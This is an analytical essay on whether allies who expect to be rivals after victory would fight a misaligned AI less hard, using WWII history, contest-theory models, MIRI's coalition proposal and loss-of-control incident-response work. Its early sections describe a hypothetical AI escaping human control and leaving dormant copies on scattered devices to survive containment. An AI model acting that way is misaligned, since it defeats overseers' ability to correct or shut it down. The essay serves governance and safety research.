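# Expected rivalry after victory and alliances against misaligned AI

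## The problem: allies who expect to become rivals

States, companies and political factions sometimes join forces against a common enemy while expecting to compete with one another after beating it. That expectation can change how hard, where and how long they fight. Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, expressed this kind of thinking bluntly in June 1941. Germany had just invaded the Soviet Union, and the United States, which had not yet entered the war, had to decide whether to help Moscow. "If we see that Germany is winning we ought to help Russia," Truman said, and if Russia was winning the United States ought to help Germany, so as to "let them kill as many as possible". He added, in remarks that Time's *National Affairs* column reprinted ten years later, that he did not want to see Hitler victorious "under any circumstances".

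Washington did not take the advice. Turner Catledge (1941), in *Our Policy Stated*, a report for the *New York Times*, quoted Truman alongside Sumner Welles, the acting secretary of state. Welles called communist dictatorship as intolerable to Americans as the Nazi kind, but he described Hitler's armies as the chief danger to the Americas and welcomed anyone who would fight them. By October Congress had approved a billion dollars' worth of supplies for the Soviet Union, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Strange Alliance*. Welles had about as low an opinion of the Soviet government as Truman did, but he focused on the immediate danger, while Truman also considered what would be left of each power after the war. Truman wanted both sides to bleed, but his rider about Hitler meant that he would not accept a German victory.

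### Misaligned AI and the joint effort against it

The same calculation could weaken a joint human effort against a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would reject. "Joint effort" here means everything the allies spend, risk or give up to defeat the common enemy. Post-victory rivalry is their competition, by force or otherwise, over the order that follows. The spoils are what the allies can divide after victory, which could be territory, wealth, technology, or control over the future.

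Researchers usually call the danger "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. In some of these scenarios there is no enemy, because people hand over control gradually. In others an AI system actively undermines human control in pursuit of its own goals, and it makes sense to talk of allies and victory only in these. Current systems already use limited abilities of this sort in certain test scenarios. The Singapore Consensus treats such findings as evidence about component abilities and does not infer that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

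If one did escape, a single country might be unable to deal with it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into two steps. Containment cuts the system off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power it needs to survive. Neutralisation then eliminates it. This may be harder, because a contained system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when people relax the containment. The mildest measures Gruetzemacher lists are closer monitoring and the isolation of particular targets. More severe measures include shutting down networks, denying the system computing infrastructure and mounting a coordinated international response. In the most severe class, governments turn off power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. If an AI has entrenched itself in several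 countries, according to Gruetzemacher, either governments coordinate or some of them violate the sovereignty of others.

A misaligned AI needs data centres, chip factories and power stations, which are also much of what makes a state powerful after the AI is defeated. A government that switches off its own loses power relative to any neighbour that keeps them running.

The joint effort could also begin before there is a misaligned AI to fight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes the proposed agreement as a kind of defensive military alliance, probably led by the United States and China. Its members would mostly give up income and a technical lead, rather than soldiers as wartime allies did.

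The two leading members already see each other as rivals over AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers in the United States produced 64.5 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers produced 24.2 percent. The report also warns that countries may face a trade-off between progress in AI and safety measures that slow it, particularly when they think others are not taking comparable measures. In July 2026 President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". Thomas Greminger of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy quotes this remark with some alarm in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

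Talks continue. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) recount a trip to China on which they presented loss of control as a risk the two countries share, two weeks before Trump met Xi Jinping there. But a commentary on the website China-US Focus says that such shared concerns have rarely led to practical cooperation, because each side first asks whether a proposal helps the other. CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, sees a contradiction in American policy, in that Washington wants to discuss the risks of frontier AI with China while increasingly treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat.

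Defeating a misaligned AI would not end this contest and might intensify it, because the winners would still know how to build powerful AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even a perfectly obedient artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, might give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. It counts the use of AGI for world domination as a catastrophe separate from misalignment. A group has more reason to attempt domination if its adversaries will not, or cannot, credibly promise never to do the same to it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make its promise believable because it will later gain from breaking it.

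### The strategy-stealing assumption

A well-known argument in AI safety suggests that human disunity need not matter very much. Its best-known statement is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which the AI researcher Paul Christiano named and examined in 2019. The assumption is roughly that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of about the same size could do something equivalent and gain about as much "flexible" influence. Flexible influence is useful for many different goals, and humans need it because they have yet to work out what they want from the long run, while an AI with one fixed goal already knows. Christiano also supposes that the humans have well-aligned AI systems to help them.

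Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. The humans could split into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and every group could copy the AI's strategy. There would then be 100 contestants with equal resources and the same strategy. By symmetry, each should expect to end up with 1 percent of the influence, so the humans together should expect to keep 99 percent.

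The mathematics behind this comes from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a game with n players, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares always sum to 1. The game is symmetric, so rearranging the players' actions rearranges their shares in the same way. An unknown fact about the environment may also affect the shares. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows how the others will play can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

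In the proof, the majority divides itself into k − 1 sub-coalitions, each as large as the minority, and each draws its actions independently from the same probability distribution that the minority uses. Nothing in the game distinguishes the minority from its k − 1 imitators, so all of them expect equal shares, and the minority can expect at most 1/k. Setting k = 100 gives Christiano's example. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that the guarantee is about as strong as it could be, because in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players cannot count on more than half the shares.

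Taylor remarks that the larger side needs no more coordination than the smaller one. The 99 groups do not have to trust or even consult one another, which makes the result attractive to anyone worried that human allies will quarrel. Another theorem in the same post shows what the groups would give up by not coordinating. In a game where the shares go to whoever picks the most popular action, a majority that chooses one action at random and plays it together can take nearly everything, while groups choosing independently have no such assurance. In reality, too, a united humanity could do better than hold its 99 percent, for example by shutting down the unaligned AI.

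So even here disunity loses the humans something, but only a bonus, because Taylor's shares always add up to one. Whatever one human group loses to another stays in human hands, and their competition destroys nothing. But war and sabotage do destroy things, and if fighting among the 99 groups ruined a fifth of everything worth having, humans who still held 99 percent of what remained would have about 79 percent of the original total. A group that copies the AI faithfully must also treat the other 98 human groups as the AI would. If the AI's best strategy includes sabotage, then in the proof the humans sabotage one another too. That doesn't reduce their combined share when the total is fixed, but it could be ruinous when the total isn't fixed.

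The symmetry also fails if the human groups stop copying the AI and spend their resources guarding against each other while the AI concentrates on winning. With a 99 to 1 advantage in resources, the humans could waste a good deal and still come out far ahead, but not if the AI held closer to half.

Neither Christiano nor Taylor presents the result as a forecast. Christiano lists ten ways the assumption could fail. In one, an AI threatens to kill people and is less fragile than they are, so they cannot usefully copy the threat. Taylor notes that copying requires some knowledge of the other side's strategy, and that in the real world the right action depends on one's situation, so it is not obvious what copying would mean. Even without these difficulties, the result would still depend on the assumption that humans lose almost nothing by being divided, and expected rivalry is a reason to doubt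 that.

### How the expectation does harm

Expected rivalry can matter even if the allies never fight each other, because they may hold back effort to keep a partner from coming out of the war too strong. Truman's proposal would have worked this way, since the United States would have stopped helping Moscow once the Red Army began to win.

Allies who expect to become rivals may also save strength for later. In one of MIRI's historical examples, the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to ally against Japan. Each had an obvious reason to keep its best troops for when the civil war resumed.

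An ally may also fight where it has the most to gain instead of where the enemy is most dangerous. The Red Army reached Eastern Europe before the British and Americans did, which created the conditions for the Cold War, according to the history site Not Even Past. A government that foresees such an outcome has reason to choose its fronts with that in mind.

Withholding knowledge is easier than any of these and harder to detect. Truman, by then president, arrived at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 without having told Stalin about the atomic bomb. In an alliance against a misaligned AI, one member might invent a way to find hidden copies of the AI and keep it secret because sharing it would reveal how that member's own systems work.

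Finally, allies may stop the war too early or too late. In March 1945 British and American officials kept the Soviets out of secret talks with German officers about a surrender in Italy, the kind of talks that make an ally fear a separate peace. In a war against an AI, Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before the AI is neutralised puts everyone back where they started. A government anxious to restart its data centres before its rivals do would be tempted to relax containment early, while a government whose rivals were suffering more from the shutdown might be tempted to prolong the shutdown.

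Such conduct is hard to recognise from outside because the same actions can have an innocent explanation. Stalin pressed Britain and the United States to open a second front in Western Europe in 1942, but they invaded North Africa instead. They had concluded that a landing in Europe that year would be militarily unsound, according to the Library of Congress's *A Memo From Stalin*. An already suspicious ally may not believe that explanation.

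Free-riding and disbelief in the threat can also cause a weak effort that looks much the same, but neither has anything to do with rivalry. A state free-rides when it leaves the common work to its allies because all of them benefit from it, and it may do this even among partners it expects to stay friends with forever. A government that doubts the AI is dangerous will do little about it, whatever it thinks of its allies.

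There are three main views of how much expected rivalry matters. The first is that it seriously weakens the joint effort. Much of the support for this view comes from economists who model conflict as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The second is that a grave enough threat overrides the rivalry. MIRI takes this position and compares superintelligence with the Nazis. The third is that allies should make an advance settlement, which is an agreement before victory on how they will share the spoils or arrange what follows. One reason for haste, given in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), is that some deals benefit both sides only while both are still uncertain how things will turn out.

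## The view that expected rivalry weakens the joint effort

In the strategy-stealing argument, quarrels among humans cause humanity as a whole no loss. Economists who model conflict usually assume instead that fighting over a prize uses up part of its value. On that assumption, allies who will have to fight each other for the spoils can expect to gain less from victory than if they could divide the spoils peacefully, so they will contribute less to winning.

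Katz and Tokatlidu (1996), in *Group competition for rents*, studied contests in which groups compete for a prize and the members of the winning group then compete for it among themselves. Theirs was the earliest model of this kind that Münster (2004) knew of when writing *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*. Wärneryd (1998), in *Distributional conflict and jurisdictional organization*, used the same two stages to study federal government.

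These economists were thinking of subsidies and jurisdictions, but their reasoning also applies to a misaligned AI if its opponents expect to struggle with each other for dominance after defeating it. The commitment problem gives them reason to expect this struggle.

### Two allies and an enemy

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, reduced the problem to three players for a laboratory experiment. Allies A and B face an enemy, C, for a prize worth V. All three choose their efforts at the same time, and nobody gets any effort back. If A and B's joint effort is e and C's effort is c, the alliance wins with probability e/(e + c), its share of the total effort.

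Suppose victory is worth v to each ally. A little more effort from either one raises the alliance's chance at a rate of c/(e + c)² per unit, and each unit costs 1. An ally keeps adding effort until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

v × c/(e + c)² = 1.

C, for whom victory is worth the whole of V, reasons in the same way and stops when

V × e/(e + c)² = 1.

Together these give v × c = V × e. The ratio of the two sides' efforts is therefore v to V, and the alliance wins with probability v/(v + V). Its joint effort is V times the square of that probability.

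The outcome now depends on v. Ke and colleagues set V at 450. A united player in the allies' place would value victory at the full 450, as C does. Each side would then spend 112.5 and win half the time.

Two allies who can count on an even split value victory at 225 each. The formula puts their chance of winning at 225/(225 + 450), or one in three. Together they spend 50, while C spends 100. The equations determine only the allies' total, so one ally might spend all 50 and the other nothing.

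Allies who will fight over the prize have to work backwards from that final fight. Once C is gone, A and B play the same kind of contest against each other, and two equal players competing for V spend V/4 each. Each therefore spends 112.5 for an even chance of winning 450. That chance is worth 225, so each ally expects to keep 112.5, or V/4, which is half of what a peaceful split would bring. The alliance now spends 18 against C's 72 and wins one time in five. If it does win, A and B will spend a total of 225 fighting each other, more than twelve times what they spent against C.

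| What the allies expect after victory | Value of victory to each ally | Joint effort | Enemy's effort | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to divide (a single united player) | 450 | 112.5 | 112.5 | 50% |
| A peaceful, even split | 225 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| A quarrel that uses up a tenth of the prize | 202.5 | 43 | 96 | 31% |
| A fight that uses up half the prize | 112.5 | 18 | 72 | 20% |

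The row for a small quarrel extends the same formula. The loss of effort depends on how much of the prize the allies expect to destroy or use up, and competition alone need not use up much. Two governments that expected to compete for markets after the war would fight almost as hard as two friendly ones. A one-in-five risk of the full fight would have the same effect as a small quarrel that was certain to happen, because both lower the expected value of victory by a tenth.

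### How much of the loss comes from rivalry

Sharing and free-riding alone cause the fall from 50 percent to 33 percent, because each ally bears the full burden of any extra effort but receives only half of the benefit. Expected rivalry causes the further fall from 33 percent to 20 percent. Sharing and free-riding reduce effort by 62.5 from the 112.5 that a united player would have exerted, and expected rivalry reduces it by another 32. Konrad (2011), in *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, a survey of the field, treats these as the two problems of the baseline model. The loss from expected rivalry is the hold-up problem, in which people invest too little in a shared success because they expect to lose part of the gain in a later dispute.

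Counting the effect of free-riding first makes rivalry look slightly less harmful than it is. If A and B could bind themselves to spend as one player against C but would still fight afterwards, victory would be worth 225 to the pair, and they would win one time in three. Free-riding alone lowers the alliance's chance of winning from a half to a third, rivalry alone does the same, and the two together lower it to a fifth.

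C wins more often and puts in less effort when the allies will fight each other after victory than when they will split the gains peacefully. C's expected payoff, after subtracting its effort, rises from 200 with a peaceful split to 288 with a fight. The allies' combined expected payoff falls from 100 to 27.

These figures also assume that C spends less when its opponents do. If C kept spending 100 regardless, allies who expected to fight each other would find it worth spending only about 6, and would win about 6 percent of the time instead of the model's one in five. A misaligned AI that prepared for a determined human alliance, and did not ease off against a half-hearted one, would therefore be more dangerous than the standard calculation implies.

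Larger alliances do even worse. Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, models alliances of any size and finds that each of n victors ends up with V/n² after the final fight, compared with V/n from a peaceful split. With those values, the formula for a single enemy gives the alliance a 1/(n² + 1) chance of winning if its members expect the final fight and a 1/(n + 1) chance if they expect a peaceful split. Five allies would therefore win one time in 26 if they expected to fight over the prize, compared with one time in six if they expected to divide it peacefully.

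### Why rivals would ally at all

If victory is worth so little, rivals might do better not to ally. In *Olson vs. Coase*, Esteban and Sákovics (2002) compared a temporary alliance of two players against a third with a free-for-all among the three. They assumed that each further unit of effort costs more than the last. They calculated the results for every distribution of strength and found none in which two players would both choose to ally. The player left outside always gained from the alliance.

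When all three players are equally strong and the prize is worth 1, each expects a payoff of 0.22 in a free-for-all. If two of them ally while wanting entirely different things, they expect 0.15 each and the outsider expects 0.41. The outsider loses 67 percent of the time in the free-for-all but only 46 percent of the time against the alliance.

Esteban and Sákovics also varied how far apart the allies' aims were. Two allies who want the same outcome have nothing to fight over later, and in their model such an alliance wins 59 percent of the time. The chance falls to 46 percent as the aims move apart. That is a real loss, but a much smaller one than in the model with V = 450, partly because rising costs limit the final fight, which uses up a quarter of the prize instead of half. The effect has the same direction in both models, but its size differs too much to apply the figure of one in five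 to a real war.

Rivals do form alliances. Esteban and Sákovics themselves mention the Soviet and American alliance against Nazi Germany, and the revolutionary coalitions in France, Mexico and Russia that broke up after winning. Their comparison may be too harsh, because a state that declines to join an alliance is not usually at war with everybody, as it would be in a free-for-all. They also rule out binding agreements, and they report that in their related work alliances could form when the members could share the gains without fighting.

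Garfinkel offers another explanation for why alliances survive even though their members know they will fight each other later. Free-riding makes every alliance fight less hard, so all sides save effort. Suppose four equal players compete for a prize of 100. If each fights alone, each spends 18.75 and has an expected net gain of 6.25. If they form two pairs, each player spends only about 3 against the other pair and has an expected net gain of about 9.4, after accounting for the fight inside the winning pair.

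A member could do better by walking out if everyone else stayed. Garfinkel counts the pairs as stable because a walkout would eventually set off a general collapse into individual fighting, and each player foresees this. Garfinkel concedes that the idea "might seem ad hoc at best" without an account of how the collapse would unfold. No alliance is stable with fewer than four players, or with five or seven, and an alliance of everyone is never stable.

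This offers little reassurance to an alliance against a single united enemy. In Garfinkel's model, the largest alliance in a stable arrangement can have at most one more member than the smallest, and three players are too few for any alliance to last, so two or more allies facing one undivided opponent are never stable. The benefit also comes from both sides reducing their effort at once. Economists tend to welcome that because they count fighting effort as waste, and Wärneryd presents the lower spending as an advantage of federalism, but allies who need to defeat a dangerous enemy don't want their own effort to fall.

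### What the result depends on

Some of the assumptions are obvious simplifications. The players know the size of the prize, care only about their own material gain and meet once. A player who loses gives up only the effort it has spent, whereas a catastrophic defeat would do further harm. Allies' efforts are simply added together, though real allies may fight more effectively together than apart. Garfinkel notes an earlier model by Stergios Skaperdas in which two of three players can form a stable alliance, but only if their combined force is greater than the sum of their separate forces.

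*Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* points out that the two-stage structure also excludes any prior agreement between the allies on how to divide the prize. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If A and B could make an even split believable, their chance of winning would return to one in three.

Competition between partners can draw effort away from the contest with another group even when both contests happen at the same time. In Münster's model, people divide their time between producing something, competing with the other group and competing with their own partners. Suppose there are two pairs, and both kinds of contest respond equally to effort. Each person spends half their time on the contest with the other pair if partners split their winnings equally, but only a quarter if partners have to compete for all of the winnings.

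A more serious difficulty is that fighting C can leave A weaker against B. The basic model rules this out by assuming that both allies start the final fight afresh, which real armies do not. *Collective Action and Intra-group Conflict with Fixed Budgets* (Konrad and Morath, 2021) instead gives each of two allies a fixed stock of resources, known only to its owner. If the allies together contribute enough to beat the enemy, whichever has more left over takes the whole prize. The paper illustrates the temptation to hold back with an episode of *Game of Thrones*, in which a queen agrees to a truce against an army of the dead while planning to let her rival do the fighting and then attack her.

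Suppose each ally's stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and beating the enemy takes 0.2. In one of the equilibria that Konrad and Morath derive, an ally contributes the entire 0.2 if it has at least 0.4 and otherwise contributes nothing. An ally with 0.3 could beat the enemy alone but holds back, because it would be left with 0.1 and would probably lose everything to its partner. Both allies hold back 16 percent of the time, and the enemy then wins, although their combined stocks fall short of 0.2 only 2 percent of the time.

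That is a clear case of rivalry causing a needless defeat, but the alliance still succeeds 84 percent of the time. Resources have no other use in this model, and an ally with enough of them can supply what the common victory requires and still expect to win the fight afterwards. Konrad and Morath conclude that such groups often overcome the problem.

In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler (2019) conclude that rivalry makes an alliance stronger, the opposite of the basic model's result. In their version, arms that an ally buys for use against the enemy also protect it against its partner, and an ally that contributes more takes a larger share of the spoils. The partners might also turn on each other before the enemy is beaten, and an ally that fears this has a strong reason to arm.

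With three equally rich powers, an alliance whose members trust each other completely wins 44 percent of the time. The figure rises to 56 percent if there is an even chance that the alliance will fall apart. It reaches 67 percent if collapse is certain, but then there is effectively no alliance, and the figure is the chance that one of the two partners wins a three-way war. If there is some chance of a break-up but it is below half, each ally can also expect to do better than under complete trust, where free-riding would have left them poorly armed.

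The effect of expected rivalry depends on whether fighting the misaligned AI leaves an ally stronger or weaker against its partners afterwards. A government that trains security teams and builds new AI systems to hunt for a misaligned AI will still have them after the victory, so fear of its partners may encourage it to do more. Shutting down its data centres, however, would leave it weaker against those partners. The argument that rivalry weakens the joint effort is most convincing for sacrifices like this, which include the halt to AI development that MIRI proposes.

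### Riker's coalition of everyone

The American political scientist William Riker was similarly pessimistic about victorious alliances, but he started from a different premise. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), he treated politics as a zero-sum game, in which winners can gain only what losers lose. In such a game, each member a coalition doesn't need takes a share of the winnings and leaves one fewer loser to take them from. Riker's "size principle" is that players form coalitions only as large as they believe will ensure victory.

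Total war upsets this arrangement because the winning coalition removes its enemy and then includes everyone who is left. Its members have no outsider to win from, so they can gain only at one another's expense. "Grand coalitions are worthless," Riker wrote, and he expected the victors to start squabbling. A worldwide alliance that destroyed a misaligned AI would fit this description more closely than the wars Riker had in mind, because no defeated state would remain outside it.

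Robert Butterworth attacked the size principle on several grounds. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, defended it with an analysis of five-player games, which supported the principle under one reasonable theory of how such games end. The zero-sum assumption is the weaker point here. Countries that have beaten a common enemy can still trade, and a coalition of everyone is far from worthless if its members produce more together than apart. Riker assumed that the victors would keep the habits of thought they had acquired in the war, but he did not claim that peace really is zero-sum.

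A falling-out after victory can weaken the war effort only if the allies foresee it and act on it. According to the French thinker Raymond Aron, they do so because each state wants to help win the war, but "without weakening itself in relation to its allies". Konrad and Morath later modelled this dilemma mathematically. Davis, in *Victims of Success?*, a research report for NATO, quotes both Riker and Aron but is sceptical of the tradition they belong to, complaining that scholars had come to treat the break-up of victorious alliances as common knowledge with little empirical research behind it.

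## The view that a grave enough threat overrides rivalry

In the basic contest model, if the enemy wins, the players lose only the effort they have spent. Most real enemies would inflict greater losses. If defeat would mean death or permanent subjection, allies may hardly care how they would divide the spoils after a victory.

A well-known illustration of this view comes from the 1985 Geneva summit. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev during a walk whether the Soviet Union would help the United States if aliens attacked it, and Gorbachev, though puzzled, agreed that it would. Economists have several explanations for why a common enemy might increase cooperation. In one group of models that De Jaegher (2021) reviews in *Common-Enemy Effects*, the threat makes each player's contribution more critical, so holding back becomes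 more dangerous.

### MIRI's defensive coalition

*The Coalition*, an essay by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, applies this reasoning to AI. It defines a defensive military coalition as one formed "to defeat an urgent external threat" and contrasts it with a mutual-defence pact such as NATO, which exists to deter an attack. MIRI thinks deterrence would fail to prevent superintelligence, because the promise of unlimited wealth and power could lead some governments and companies to pursue it despite any threat. The coalition would therefore have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

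The essay lists seven alliances between rivals. Athens and Sparta competed for leadership of Greece but fought Xerxes together in 481–479 BC, and several cities in their league suspended wars with each other to join the fight. Venice feared Spanish power and often traded with the Ottomans, yet it joined Spain and the Papal States against them in 1571 and helped win at Lepanto. Britain and France fought Russia together in the Crimea 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars. Russia and Japan were on the same side in the First World War, nine years after their own war. The list also includes the truce in the Chinese civil war and the alliance against Hitler. The seventh case is the campaign against the Islamic State from 2014 to 2019, in which the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq. Turkey and the Kurdish YPG also both opposed the Islamic State, though Turkey considered the YPG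 terrorists.

MIRI's main example is the Second World War. Winston Churchill was a fervent lifelong anti-communist, but when Germany invaded the Soviet Union he told the British that the past, "with its crimes, its follies, its tragedies, flashes away". MIRI expects governments to react the same way if they come to see superintelligence as at least as serious a threat as the Nazis. Old rivalries would then be "a luxury that can no longer be afforded". Governments will also spend heavily against such a threat. The war cost the United States more than 40 percent of annual GDP at its peak, and MIRI expects a halt to AI development to be much cheaper, though the halt might still slow economic growth.

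The list shows that bitter rivals can join forces. It is weaker evidence about how hard they fight once allied, because members can still hold back. MIRI also chose cases in which a coalition formed, so the list omits rivals who stayed apart and lost separately. Some of the partners it names, including Athens and Sparta, later fought each other.

MIRI writes that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and that members often start thinking about what comes next while the conflict is still going on. Its example is Bretton Woods, where the Allies designed the postwar financial system during the war. MIRI considers this foresight an advantage. A halt would give people time to study and solve the problems of superintelligence, after which the halt could end.

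But a government that expects the halt to end may also expect the AI race to resume, and will want a good starting position. It could keep its best researchers together, continue to build power stations, or interpret the rules on permitted research loosely. The planning at Bretton Woods was more encouraging, because the delegates meant to share the order they were designing.

MIRI acknowledges that critics could say the threat isn't clear, isn't external, or can't be defeated. It answers that the threat will become clearer with time, hopefully soon enough to act, and that one can easily imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power. The second answer is less convincing. The alliance against Hitler fought an army that none of its members owned, but the data centre would stand on some country's territory, and a company that hoped to profit from it would probably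 own it.

One reader replied that the coalition's members might not need to fear misalignment, because even an obedient AGI is terrifying in the hands of an opponent. The reader hoped that the United States and China would stop everyone else from building AGI, as the United States and the Soviet Union had limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Each would share the benefits with its own allies and use its AGI to defend itself against the other camp. This coalition might be easier to form, but its members would plan from the start to remain rivals after victory.

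### Cooperation that costs less

Greminger asks for less than MIRI does. He argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that a shared perception of the threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. He cites precedents including international action on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. He favours the Strategic Foresight Group's proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risk, under which states would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together.

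These are reasons to expect talks, and perhaps agreement on inexpensive measures. They are less helpful for predicting whether a government would switch off its data centres while a rival might keep some running. Countries that protected the ozone layer gave up chemicals they did not need for defence against each other.

The Cold War is a closer comparison. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that East and West each considered the other a terrible threat to humanity, yet treated nuclear annihilation as different in kind from ideological defeat. They cooperated on a direct line between Washington and Moscow and on nonproliferation treaties. It concludes that campaigners against superintelligence should not package any other issue with human survival, because a coalition whose members must first agree on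 a long list of questions will break up. Fear of a common catastrophe limited the superpowers' rivalry and made some cooperation possible, but both kept their nuclear arsenals.

### Adding the cost of defeat

The three-player contest from the previous section can represent this argument with one extra quantity. The figures that follow are new calculations based on that model, not published results. Suppose that each ally suffers a loss L if the enemy, C, wins. Victory is worth v to an ally as before, and it also spares the ally the loss, so the ally now has v + L at stake. The alliance's chance of winning becomes

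(v + L)/(v + L + V).

*Dividing the Spoils* (Kuang, Lu and Zhu, 2026), a study of contests between teams, applies the same reasoning to payments to the losers. A player's effort depends on the difference between the payoffs from winning and losing, so players try less hard if they are paid when they lose. By the same logic, they try harder if defeat harms them.

If the prize V stays at 450 and the loss L is ten times as large, at 4,500, allies who will share the prize peacefully each have 225 + 4,500 at stake and win 91.3 percent of the time. Allies who will fight over it each have 112.5 + 4,500 at stake and win 91.1 percent of the time. The expected fight lowers their joint effort only from 375 to 374, compared with a drop from 50 to 18 when there is no loss L.

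| Loss to each ally in defeat | Chance of winning if the allies will share peacefully | Chance of winning if they will fight each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 45 | 37.5% | 25.9% |
| 450 | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 4,500 | 91.3% | 91.1% |

Each ally still loses 112.5 in the quarrel after victory, but that is very little compared with 4,500. Even if each ally's loss from defeat is no more than the value of the whole prize, expected rivalry lowers the alliance's chance of winning by only about four percentage points.

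The alliance's high chance of victory is a less secure result than the small effect of rivalry because it depends on C still having only 450 at stake. A misaligned AI might have as much to lose as its opponents if they intend to destroy it. If C also loses 4,500 in defeat, the alliance's chance of winning falls to 48.8 percent when the allies will share peacefully and 48.2 percent when they will fight, so rivalry still does little harm.

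A grave threat does less to reduce the effect of free-riding than the effect of expected rivalry. Each ally considers its own loss of 4,500 and ignores its partner's. If the two acted as one player and counted both losses, they would win 95.5 percent of the time against an enemy with 450 at stake. Free-riding lowers their chance of winning by about four percentage points, while expecting a later fight lowers it by a fifth of a point.

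All of this assumes that the allies start their final fight with fresh resources. Konrad and Morath's model, in which the allies have fixed stocks, is a harder test of this view. In the earlier example, an ally with a stock of 0.3 held back the 0.2 needed to beat the enemy, and the alliance failed 16 percent of the time.

Now suppose that each ally also loses as much from defeat as the prize is worth. In one equilibrium, every ally that has at least 0.2 then contributes 0.2. An ally with 0.3 could still raise its chance of taking the prize from 20 to 30 percent by holding back, but it would also run a 20 percent risk of common defeat, which outweighs the gain. The alliance now fails only 4 percent of the time. So a grave threat can overcome the temptation to save strength even when fighting the enemy weakens an ally, provided that one ally's contribution is enough to win.

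### When rivalry makes allies fight harder

Competition for the spoils can increase the joint effort if allies win a larger share by doing more against the enemy. Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, studied groups that compete for a prize while each member decides how much to contribute. Under Nitzan's sharing rule, as *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* describes it, members divide one part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to their efforts. The proportional part works as what the economist Mancur Olson called a selective incentive, a reward that depends on each member's own actions.

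Suppose A and B divide the entire prize in proportion to effort, so that an ally supplying 60 percent of the joint effort receives 60 percent of the prize, and suppose defeat brings no additional loss. A's expected winnings are the alliance's chance of victory times A's share of the joint effort, times V. The joint effort cancels out, leaving A's share of the three players' total effort, times V. Each ally therefore faces the same choice as a player in a three-way free-for-all.

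If the allies divide the whole prize by effort, each of the three players spends 100 in equilibrium. The alliance then outspends C by 200 to 100 and wins with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 if the allies split the prize equally. More generally, if they divide a fraction s of the prize by effort and the rest equally, they win with probability (1 + s)/3. Dividing half the prize by effort gives them a 50 percent chance, the same as a single united player.

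Division by effort lowers C's expected gain from 200 to 50, but each ally still expects a net gain of 50, because the additional effort uses up the additional winnings. Two allies who cared only about the prize would therefore have no reason to prefer this rule, but they would have a good reason if they also feared defeat. If defeat meant a loss of 4,500 for each, they would win 95.7 percent of the time.

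This favourable result requires the allies to measure one another's effort and to respect the measurement after C is gone. An army that keeps the territory it captures needs no such promise, and the same might apply to a government that captures a misaligned AI's data centres or factories. But an ally rewarded with the data centres it captures will target the poorly defended ones, which may not be the ones that matter. In the model of Kuang and colleagues, each team's manager promises rewards before the fighting starts and gives the most to battles where effort makes a difference, the two sides are closely matched, and the result is likely to decide the whole contest. Sharing rewards simply by effort or by territory would often divide them differently.

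The rule also fits poorly with a halt to AI development, where members contribute by giving something up. The member that shut down the most computing power would have the largest claim on the later benefits but would be poorly placed to enforce it.

### Whether the allies believe in the loss

The loss can influence allies only if they take the possibility seriously, but they don't have to be certain of it. A government that puts a 1 percent chance on a loss of 4,500 will treat it as an average loss of 45. The expected fight then lowers the alliance's chance of winning from 37.5 to 25.9 percent, almost as large a drop as in the original model. At a 10 percent chance, the average loss is 450 and most of the effect of rivalry disappears.

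The rivals may also disagree about the threat. MIRI considers it plausible that either the United States or China will be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other doubts this enough to hesitate. In the contest model, this disagreement does surprisingly little damage. If A believes in the loss of 4,500 and B dismisses it, A supplies the entire joint effort and the alliance still wins about 91 percent of the time.

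That works only when one ally can make up for the other. *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* compares a defence whose value equals the sum of the players' efforts with one whose value equals the smallest effort. It associates the second kind with an intelligent enemy, which can look for the weakest point. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each player is better off cooperating if the other does too. Cooperation is possible but not assured, and a player gains nothing by contributing more than its partner.

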